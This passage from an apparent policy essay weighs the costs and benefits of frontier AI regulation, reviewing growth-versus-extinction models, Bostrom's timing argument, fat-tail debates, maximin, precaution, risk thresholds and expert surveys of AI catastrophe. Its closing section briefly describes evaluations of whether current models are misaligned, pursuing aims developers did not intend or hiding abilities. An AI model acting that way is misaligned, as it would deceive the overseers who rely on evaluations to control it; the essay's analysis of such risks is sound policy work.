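In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) expects AI to help governments notice and assess other dangers, such as those from biotechnology, before they become disasters. Cost-benefit studies usually leave out this benefit. If McGinnis is right, slowing AI could cause deaths as well as reduce incomes. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* discusses a similar argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who think that concern for humanity's survival should usually favor faster technological progress.

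McGinnis weighs the risk against all the benefits AI will bring, but a rule gives up only the benefits it delays or prevents. Disagreement among experts also doesn't make a risk zero, and the expected-benefit formula can give a large benefit even when the probability is small. His objection about identifying dangerous research is strong against a law that bans some lines of work, but much weaker against one like SB 53, which requires developers to disclose what they find and so could supply the knowledge he wants regulators to wait for.

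### How much risk is faster growth worth?

McGinnis doesn't estimate the gains. Jones (2024) does in *The AI Dilemma*, by asking what chance of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. The results below come from the 2023 working paper.

In the first of the paper's two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. It should continue as long as

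value of a year of life / yearly consumption < growth rate / yearly risk

A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. That is below the threshold of 10, so it is worth starting. As people get richer, this ratio rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, however rich people already are. In that case, they would run the AI for 40 years, until consumption was 55 times today's level, and accept a 33% chance of extinction over that period. But if the yearly risk were 2%, the right side would be 5 and the same people would never start.

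Economists often assume that the value of extra consumption falls faster than this. They measure how fast it falls with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which equals 1 for logarithmic utility. At γ = 2, people would stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% risk. At γ = 3, they would stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% risk.

The second model is a single gamble. Either everyone dies at once, or growth is 10% a year forever instead of 2%. The highest acceptable risk is

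1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

| Risk aversion, γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In later slides, Jones gives the three main results as 33%, "2% or less" and 25%. The second figure fits γ = 3 but not γ = 2.

The sharp drop between the first two rows occurs because satisfaction has an upper limit at γ = 2 but not with logarithmic utility, where great wealth can make up for a large risk. Suppose a year of life today provides 6 units of satisfaction. At γ = 2, no amount of consumption could raise that above 7, and ordinary growth would already take people much of the way there. They would therefore gain little from getting rich sooner, but would lose all of that satisfaction if they died.

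Longer life doesn't run into that limit, because each added year is worth about as much as the last. Jones assumes that AI could cut the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The model discounts later years, so this raises the value of a life by only about a third. A gamble that multiplies what you have by four-thirds is worth taking if the chance of losing everything is below one in four, which is roughly where the 25% comes from. The model also treats dying from AI as no worse for a person than dying from cancer.

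The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

The table also compares AI with never having AI, whereas most frontier AI rules would at most delay it. Under the same equations with γ = 2, delaying the 10% growth by a year is worthwhile if it lowers a small risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve mortality, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.65 points. A rule that lowered it by 0.1 points, as the sample rule does in the extinction case, could therefore justify a delay of about six months if AI only raises growth, and about eight weeks if it also halves mortality.

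Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Tom Houlden added it in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post that summarizes and extends Jones's paper. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the original results on pauses. In the corrected results, some pauses are worthwhile.

Growiec and Prettner found that society would give up at least 10% of its consumption forever to remove a 1% risk. This result can be reconciled with the more permissive rows of Jones's table, because people can value safety that highly and still accept a larger risk if the reward is a much longer life. In Jones's own model, people without AI would give up a similar share, about 11.5% at γ = 2, to remove the same 1% risk.

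### Bostrom on waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to AI risk, now centers his argument on longer life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

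Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then beats never launching it if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

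In practice society could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom calculates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. Some of the results are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Future years discounted at | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | 0% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
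| 50% | 0% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| None | 3% | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 10% | 3% | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about two percentage points of risk. But in this model, a person with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would succeed about 80% of the time. That loss is also about two points, so a long wait isn't worthwhile.

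The 2.5% annual death rate is much too high for the near future. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today will die decades from now. With a more realistic death rate, the best delay in this case is roughly ten years instead of eight months.

The conclusion also depends on ignoring some things people care about. One reader of the forum version objected that people want happy lives for their children and don't want the world to end. According to the reply, concern for children does favor waiting longer, but people also want their parents to live. In the PDF, Bostrom calls it "clear" that fairly early superintelligence would raise life expectancy, while in the forum version he calls it "plausible", which is easier to defend.

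Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. Bostrom favors reaching superintelligence quickly in many cases, but often recommends a pause before deploying it. Safety work should go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so a pause achieves most then. In eight scenarios with a starting risk of 20%, the best pause at that stage ranges from zero to 1.3 years. In this model, a rule that slowed early research would be harmful, but one that enabled a short pause before deployment could be valuable.

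### The delay that would cancel the sample rule's benefit

In the million-death case, the sample rule has an expected benefit of $10 billion. Suppose that complying with it were free and its only cost were a delay in AI's economic gains. If AI speeds up growth, starting a year late leaves output lower in every later year by about the extra growth rate. Over a decade,

loss from a year's delay = extra growth × total output over the decade

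For a $30 trillion economy that would grow by 2% a year without AI, the results are:

| Extra growth from AI | Output lost if AI comes a year late | Delay that costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a year | $0.33 trillion | 11 days |
| 1 point a year | $3.5 trillion | 1 day |
| 8 points a year, as in Jones's model | $41 trillion | 2 hours |

Health gains would make the limit on delay just as short. If AI halved a 1% annual death rate in the US, it would save 1.7 million lives a year. At a VSL of $10 million, a five-hour delay would cost $10 billion. Most of the people saved would be old, so an analyst who valued their remaining years instead of using one VSL for everyone would allow a longer delay, but probably still less than a few days.

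If the rule guards against the death of all 340 million Americans, its expected benefit is $3.4 trillion. A delay of about a year would cancel that benefit if AI adds one percentage point to growth, as would a delay of about a month if AI adds eight. In Jones's model, the delay could last six months in the second case. The results differ mainly because a dollar total gives extra income the same weight however rich people become.

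These figures assume that the rule delays all of AI's economic benefits. A frontier AI rule would delay only new models, and people would keep using the old ones. Suppose each year's new models are worth $36.5 billion a year more than the ones they replace, and the rule delays every release by ten days. Each delay costs $1 billion, so ten years of delays would cancel the rule's $10 billion benefit. If each late release also pushed back the next one, the tenth would be 100 days late and the total loss would be $55 billion. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the delays would accumulate from one release to the next.

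### Compliance costs

Staff time is easier to count than lost growth, but the estimates are still poor. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), an American Enterprise Institute article, reviews several, only one of which concerns frontier developers. That estimate is for a rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report every quarter. The department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each.

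Business groups told the department that this was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that each developer would pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year hours as a compliance officer would. Claude estimated 1,140, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. Rinehart takes the chatbots' answers across several rules as a sign that official estimates are too low. For this rule, though, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure, and none of the chatbots had records of actual compliance costs.

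Official estimates deserve little trust either. A 2018 Government Accountability Office review, cited by Rinehart, found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Agency staff often rely on their own judgment, and hardly anyone checks the estimates afterward.

The largest figures in the article come from California privacy rules that cover up to 52,326 ordinary businesses. For the risk-assessment rule, state economists multiplied 120 hours by an average wage of $56.40 and by the number of businesses, then averaged three scenarios to get a first-year cost of $207 million. They expected it to cost $31 million to $62 million a year after that. Rinehart gives the ten-year cost as $4.4 billion to $7 billion, but these inputs add up to about $450 million to $700 million. The ten-year totals for the rule on automated decisions are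 also about ten times too high.

The highest cost estimate for the Commerce Department's rule is about $12 million a year for 15 companies, a little over 1% of the sample rule's cost. Over ten years, a reporting rule that cheap would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a million-death catastrophe by about 1 in 80,000. Audits would add to the cost, but paperwork alone is unlikely to make a frontier AI rule fail a cost-benefit test, and the case for restraint depends much more on delay.

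### Irreversible harm and rules that delay little

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied technologies that bring both large benefits and large harms. According to Jones's summary, they found that adopting such a technology later can be best if the harm is partly irreversible.

Suppose a technology would add $1 trillion a year but has a 5% chance of doing $40 trillion of permanent damage. A year of testing would show whether it is dangerous. Waiting would cost $1 trillion and avoid an expected loss of $2 trillion, so it would be worthwhile. If society could instead stop the damage after the first $4 trillion, the expected loss would be only $0.2 trillion, and it would be better to start immediately and learn from experience.

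McGinnis also wants to wait for better information, but he would delay the regulation instead of the technology. A legislature can repeal a bad disclosure law, but it can't recover the growth lost in the meantime or bring back people who died waiting for a cure, and nobody can reverse an extinction. The argument for delaying AI is strongest when researchers would learn a lot about the danger in a short wait, and it fails if they would learn nothing.

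Many rules might cause almost no delay. SB 53, for example, doesn't require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. They can write a safety framework while they train the model, and they report incidents after they happen. The benefits forgone under such a law could be close to zero, in which case most of the calculations about lost growth wouldn't apply.

Minimum safety standards, which the Commerce Department might set under the Great American AI Act, are more likely to delay a release. If developers had to fix a dangerous model before releasing it, the models that did worst in testing would face the longest delays. In Bostrom's model, the optimal delay is also longer for riskier systems when tests can help identify them.

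## The case for deciding without an expected-value figure

The cases for heavy spending and for restraint both multiply huge stakes by a guessed probability. Some critics think a decision about a frontier AI rule shouldn't depend on the resulting figure. They argue that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that the figure may depend almost entirely on the most extreme outcomes, which people understand least. They would choose rules by other means, such as worst-case reasoning or fixed limits on risk.

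### No base rate and no agreed model

Analysts face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that should produce them. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), this has been a major blind spot in American cost-benefit analysis, whose techniques work best when analysts can quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has grounds for an answer. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help, because the result depends on how the analyst lists them. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is 50%, but it rises to 67% if the analyst splits "catastrophe" into "extinction" and "a smaller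 catastrophe".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton apply this doubt to AI policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). Insurers usually estimate risk from past records, which doesn't work here because no past event resembles extinction by AI. Scientists have never seen a giant asteroid strike, but they can estimate the chance of one by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to work out how large an impact would be catastrophic. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to human extinction. That leaves personal judgment, and in one long forecasting tournament the high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from expert forecasters.

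In their view, a good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different questions, a standard scoring method would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably who was better. A forecaster could therefore overstate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing. About 100,000 forecasts would be enough if both forecasters answered the same questions, and about 1,000 if all the questions concerned events with a true chance below 1%. Even then, skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

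Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They think a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people burdened by them, and that it can't do so with numbers those people can reasonably reject. They support government policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but they oppose restricting AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

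In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical estimates. People make claims about the future anyway, and words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Numbers also let people find inconsistencies in their views that they couldn't find with such words alone. Hickman imagines a skeptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million, but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The skeptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. Since 1% of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 100,000, the skeptic's starting estimate should be at least ten times higher.

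Hickman also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put its chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on February 11, two weeks before it happened. This is good evidence that forecasters can estimate the chance of an event with few close precedents. It is weaker evidence for forecasts of extinction, because the Metaculus forecasters were looking only months ahead and could watch Russian troops gathering.

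### When the worst outcomes dominate the total

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found a different problem while studying climate change. Usually the largest possible losses are so unlikely that they add little to the expected loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008), he showed that the expected loss can grow without limit if probabilities fall too slowly as losses rise. The invented numbers below compare a danger whose probability falls 20-fold with each tenfold increase in the loss and one whose probability falls only 5-fold:

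| Loss | Probability (20-fold falls) | Expected loss | Probability (5-fold falls) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | $0.5 billion | 2% | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.025% | $0.25 billion | 0.4% | $4 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.00125% | $0.13 billion | 0.08% | $8 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.00006% | $0.06 billion | 0.016% | $16 billion |
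| Total so far | | $1.9 billion | | $31 billion |

If the probability falls 20-fold with each row, adding rows never brings the total above $2 billion. If it falls 5-fold, each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit as rows are added, and the last row always supplies more than half of it.

A distribution has fat tails when extreme outcomes stay fairly likely. Weitzman thought such distributions were natural for unfamiliar dangers. Analysts have to use limited data, with few disasters or none, to estimate how widely outcomes vary. If they knew the variation, they might use a bell curve, which makes extreme outcomes vanishingly rare. Allowing for the chance that they have underestimated the variation fattens the tails.

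Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two probability curves for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For 10°C or more, the fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4% chance, about 20,000 times the bell curve's figure of less than 1 in a million. Experience of moderate warming can't show which curve is right.

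Weitzman's full result, the "dismal theorem", concerns welfare rather than dollars. In many economic models, the harm from lost consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so with fat tails the expected harm can be infinite. Weitzman made it finite by capping the harm with something like a VSL for the whole of civilization, but the result then depended heavily on the cap. An estimate for AI could depend on its cap in the same way. Counting deaths at a VSL of $10 million caps the American loss at $3,400 trillion, which keeps the expected loss finite, but the extinction case may still account for most of it.

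Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a speculative probability can't justify costly restrictions. Weitzman starts from the same lack of evidence but reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that a possible disaster is harder to ignore the more speculative its probability is.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He explained why in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. Fat tails alone aren't enough: by the usual definition both dangers in the table have them, but only one total grows without limit. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the theorem requires

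risk aversion > 1 + k

where k measures how quickly the probability of an economic collapse falls as the collapse gets worse. From declines in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he took k to be about 3. Risk aversion would then have to be at least 4, more than people normally show. For the very worst declines his estimates of k were nearer 2.3, which lowers the threshold to 3.3, not far above the highest value Jones tried. None of these declines came close to extinction, so they say little about the tail that matters for AI.

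Nordhaus also objected to treating any harm as infinite, because if zero consumption were infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a strike were 1 in 10 billion. At $10 million per statistical life, the expected loss from that risk is about $8 million worldwide. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered that Nordhaus used the same kind of welfare function in his own climate models, so if its extreme results are a reason to distrust it, the models' moderate results also depend on a questionable choice.

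Nordhaus's most useful point for a legislator is that the theorem does not include any policies. Treating extinction as an infinite loss could not help anyone choose a frontier AI rule, because a rule that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth as much as one that eliminated it. A rule that raised the chance by one in a trillion would be infinitely harmful. Nordhaus still thought analysts should watch for extreme dangers, including "robotic enslavement".

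### Choosing by the worst outcome

Under the maximin rule, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the odds are unknown, the second seems wiser. Gardiner, who builds on John Rawls, would use maximin only when nobody knows the probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable but realistic, and people care little about the gains they give up.

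The last condition is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst outcomes would also eliminate extraordinary gains in income, health and safety. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general, but thinks it can make sense when the tails are fat or the probabilities are unknown. He would first ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people lose by avoiding it. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, maximin would require banning it, but Sunstein might allow it because the possible loss is small.

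Maximin also gives an odd answer for the sample rule. Extinction would still be possible under the rule, and the country would be $10 billion poorer, so the worst outcome is slightly worse than without the rule. Applied strictly, maximin rejects any rule that only makes a catastrophe less likely. It could favor a worldwide ban that removed the danger, but then the worst outcome might be some other disaster that AI would have prevented. Sunstein's two questions are more favorable to the sample rule, because $10 billion is tiny compared with the loss of everyone, but legislators would still need some reason to think the rule would work.

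### A legal duty of precaution

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They say the principle now also covers public health and dangerous technologies, and they combine it with the right to life in human rights law to argue that states must act even though scientists disagree about whether the danger exists.

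The precautionary principle's legal status is uncertain. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as general law, although a law-of-the-sea tribunal saw a trend in that direction in 2011. Even if the duty exists, it doesn't determine whether a legislature should require incident reports, license developers or stop them. Because the principle refers to "cost-effective" measures, applying it still requires comparing costs and benefits.

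Opponents of a rule can also appeal to precaution. Delaying AI might delay a cure for a disease, and that harm is also uncertain, serious and, for the people who die waiting, irreversible. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Druzin and colleagues think humanity may get only one chance to keep control of advanced AI, which partly answers the objection. Society could still enjoy most of the delayed benefits later, but it could not undo extinction. That answer still requires comparing the sizes of two harms, as cost-benefit analysis does.

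### Fixed limits on risk

Regulators of other dangerous technologies often set a maximum acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's yearly risk of killing a given member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

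Suppose a legislature applied the higher British limit to the whole AI industry. A 1% chance of extinction over a decade gives each person about a 1-in-1,000 risk of death a year, ten times the limit. The sample rule would lower the decade's risk only to 0.9%, so the legislature would have to demand much larger reductions, whatever they cost. If the decade's risk were 0.05% instead, the industry would already meet the limit and the legislature might do nothing. Yet by the cost-benefit formula, the sample rule's benefits would be 340 times its cost if the risk were 1% and 17 times if it were 0.05%.

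A limit also requires an estimate of the risk, so deep uncertainty remains a problem. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable, and that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They would use limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much extra risk of, say, a biological attack is acceptable, then work out which abilities would raise a model's risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. It would then test for those abilities, which are easier to measure than risk.

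Someone still has to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues say this means weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safety should count, and allowing for uncertainty about all of them. Copying the aviation limit would avoid that work, but it may not suit a technology with different dangers and benefits.

### Measures that cost little if the danger is small

In a 2026 report on the risks of AI systems that automate AI research, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, instead looked for measures the country would have little reason to regret. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of that automation, but the institute was unsure whether slowing it would do more good than harm. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, summarizes the results.

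To qualify, a measure must have low costs or clear benefits even if the feared risk proves unlikely. It must target only serious, irreversible harms and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It also shouldn't put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

One recommendation is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, less than a tenth of the sample rule's cost. Others include better defenses against cyberattacks and disease, which would be useful whatever happens with AI. The institute also wants Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, require incident reporting, and protect whistleblowers. But it opposes a legal mandate to publish information about the science of AI progress.

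Narayanan and Kapoor could support some of these measures without accepting anyone's estimate of extinction risk, which is an advantage in a divided legislature. But "low cost" still needs a standard. The sample rule costs about $3 per American a year, which may sound low, though $10 billion over a decade is a lot to spend on a danger that may not exist. The institute's list also includes tighter controls on chip exports, which would reduce American companies' sales.

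The test also deals mainly with regret over doing too much. A country that adopted only cheap measures may regret doing too little if the danger turns out to be large. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether policies should also be "on balance helpful even if the risk is high". The institute partly addresses this by asking the government to set risk thresholds in advance that would trigger stronger action.

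### The cost-benefit reply

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that these methods still weigh costs against benefits, but less openly. Leaving out the figures can also hide waste. Mueller and Stewart found a gap in cost-effectiveness between cockpit doors and air marshals that a general appeal to precaution would not have revealed.

Some economists go further and say that every choice implies a probability, so decision-makers might as well state it. Sunstein replies that an observer could also calculate probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strange noises, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. Similarly, a legislature's vote on an AI rule could imply a probability without giving anyone a reason to trust that probability.

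Sunstein also thinks that complete ignorance is rare in regulation and that officials can often give a range. Break-even analysis can then settle some cases. If legislators agree that the chance of a million-death catastrophe this decade is between 1% and 5%, and that the sample rule would cut that chance by a tenth, the rule at least breaks even anywhere in that range.

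## How likely catastrophe is, and how far that moves the result

A probability range of 1% to 5% would settle the million-death case for the sample rule, but experts are far from agreeing on a range. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI that run from effectively zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

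Published figures vary partly because they measure different outcomes, such as human extinction or a million deaths, over different periods, such as five years or the rest of the century. The sample rule runs for ten years, so an analyst needs a ten-year probability for a catastrophe of the same size as the loss in the formula. Hardly any published forecast matches both exactly. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep all such forecasts out of policy, but most of the cost-benefit cases depend on them.

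### Where expert opinion stands in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. Its ninth round ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and it asked for the probability in two different futures. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

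| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. An analyst who wants a single figure has to estimate how likely rapid progress is. If these were the only two futures and they were equally likely, the chance of catastrophe by 2030 would be about 0.54%. If rapid progress had a 10% chance, it would be about 0.17%.

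Forecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which implies about a one-in-three chance of one by then.

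Fifty deaths at a VSL of $10 million are a loss of $500 million, so cutting even a 35% chance of one such event by a tenth is worth only $17.5 million. If the event does $100 billion of damage, the same cut is worth $3.5 billion, still well below the sample rule's $10 billion cost.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reported much higher probabilities for the near term. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts, who rated risks in their own fields over three rounds and could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming companies and governments add no new safety measures, the experts' average probability of catastrophe by late 2030 was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.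 The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

These percentages are hard to use in a cost-benefit case because the definition covers such different losses. The $10 trillion loss from a million deaths is a hundred times the $100 billion threshold. Cutting a 21.5% risk by a tenth would be worth $215 billion if the loss were $10 trillion, but $2.15 billion if it were $100 billion. An expert could also have been thinking of something with no obvious price, such as the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. The categories also overlap, so adding up the 18 probabilities would double-count some catastrophes.

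As of March 2026, the average estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. About three percentage points of that came from AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*.

### Two older sources that analysts still cite

Jones is one of many who cite the survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the fall of 2023 they got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of the people they contacted. They asked about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave different random groups different versions of the question:

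| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate is 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances overall. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can easily jump from 5% to 10%, but the mean is also higher for loss of control.

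Neither median is a forecast for the next decade. Spread evenly over a century, a 5% risk is about 0.5% per decade and a 10% risk about 1%. The question also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, and a VSL doesn't cover those. The survey is therefore weaker support for Jones. Once his model includes the cost of every year of spending, the ten-year risk has to exceed about 2.4% before any spending is worthwhile. A researcher who gave the 5% median answer would have to expect about half of that risk to fall in the next ten years to reach that level.

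The other common source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists spent June to October 2022 forecasting the same disasters. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their medians for human extinction from any cause by 2100: 6% for the specialists and 1% for the superforecasters. For AI alone, the median forecasts were:

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
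|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' extinction estimates differ 200-fold for 2030 but only about eightfold for 2100. This is a problem for anyone assessing a ten-year rule, because it covers the years on which the forecasters disagree most.

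The table also shows that spreading a century's risk evenly over the years can overstate near-term risk. Doing that with the experts' 12% would give about 1.3% by 2030, nearly four times their own forecast of 0.35%. A ten-year rule could still be credited with reducing some of the later risk if its effects lasted, for example because it trained a body of competent auditors, but the analyst would have to argue for that separately.

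### Who answers, and what they read first

Only about 30 AI experts answered the tournament's AI questions. Of the tournament's specialists in all fields, 42% had been to meetups of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Self-selection was extreme in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, their median answer to a slightly altered version of the researcher survey's first question was between 40% and 60%.

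The estimates could also be biased downward. Field found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Some low estimates may therefore come from people who haven't considered the arguments, just as some high ones come from people who joined the field because the arguments convinced them. It's hard to think of a panel free of both problems.

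The wording of a question can change the estimate even more than the choice of whom to ask. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues mention, college graduates' median estimate of AI's existential risk was 5% with one wording, but 1 in 15 million after seeing the odds of other rare events. At 10% effectiveness, the sample rule's benefit in the extinction case would be $17 trillion with the first estimate and about $23 million with the second. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so wording may affect their answers less.

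The baseline in the formula is the chance of catastrophe without the rule, whereas someone forecasting the real future will allow for the rules that governments are likely to adopt. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If forecasters expect such measures to work, their figures are too low to use as a baseline.

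### Judgments about the models in use now

Evaluators have also examined whether current models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is low. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

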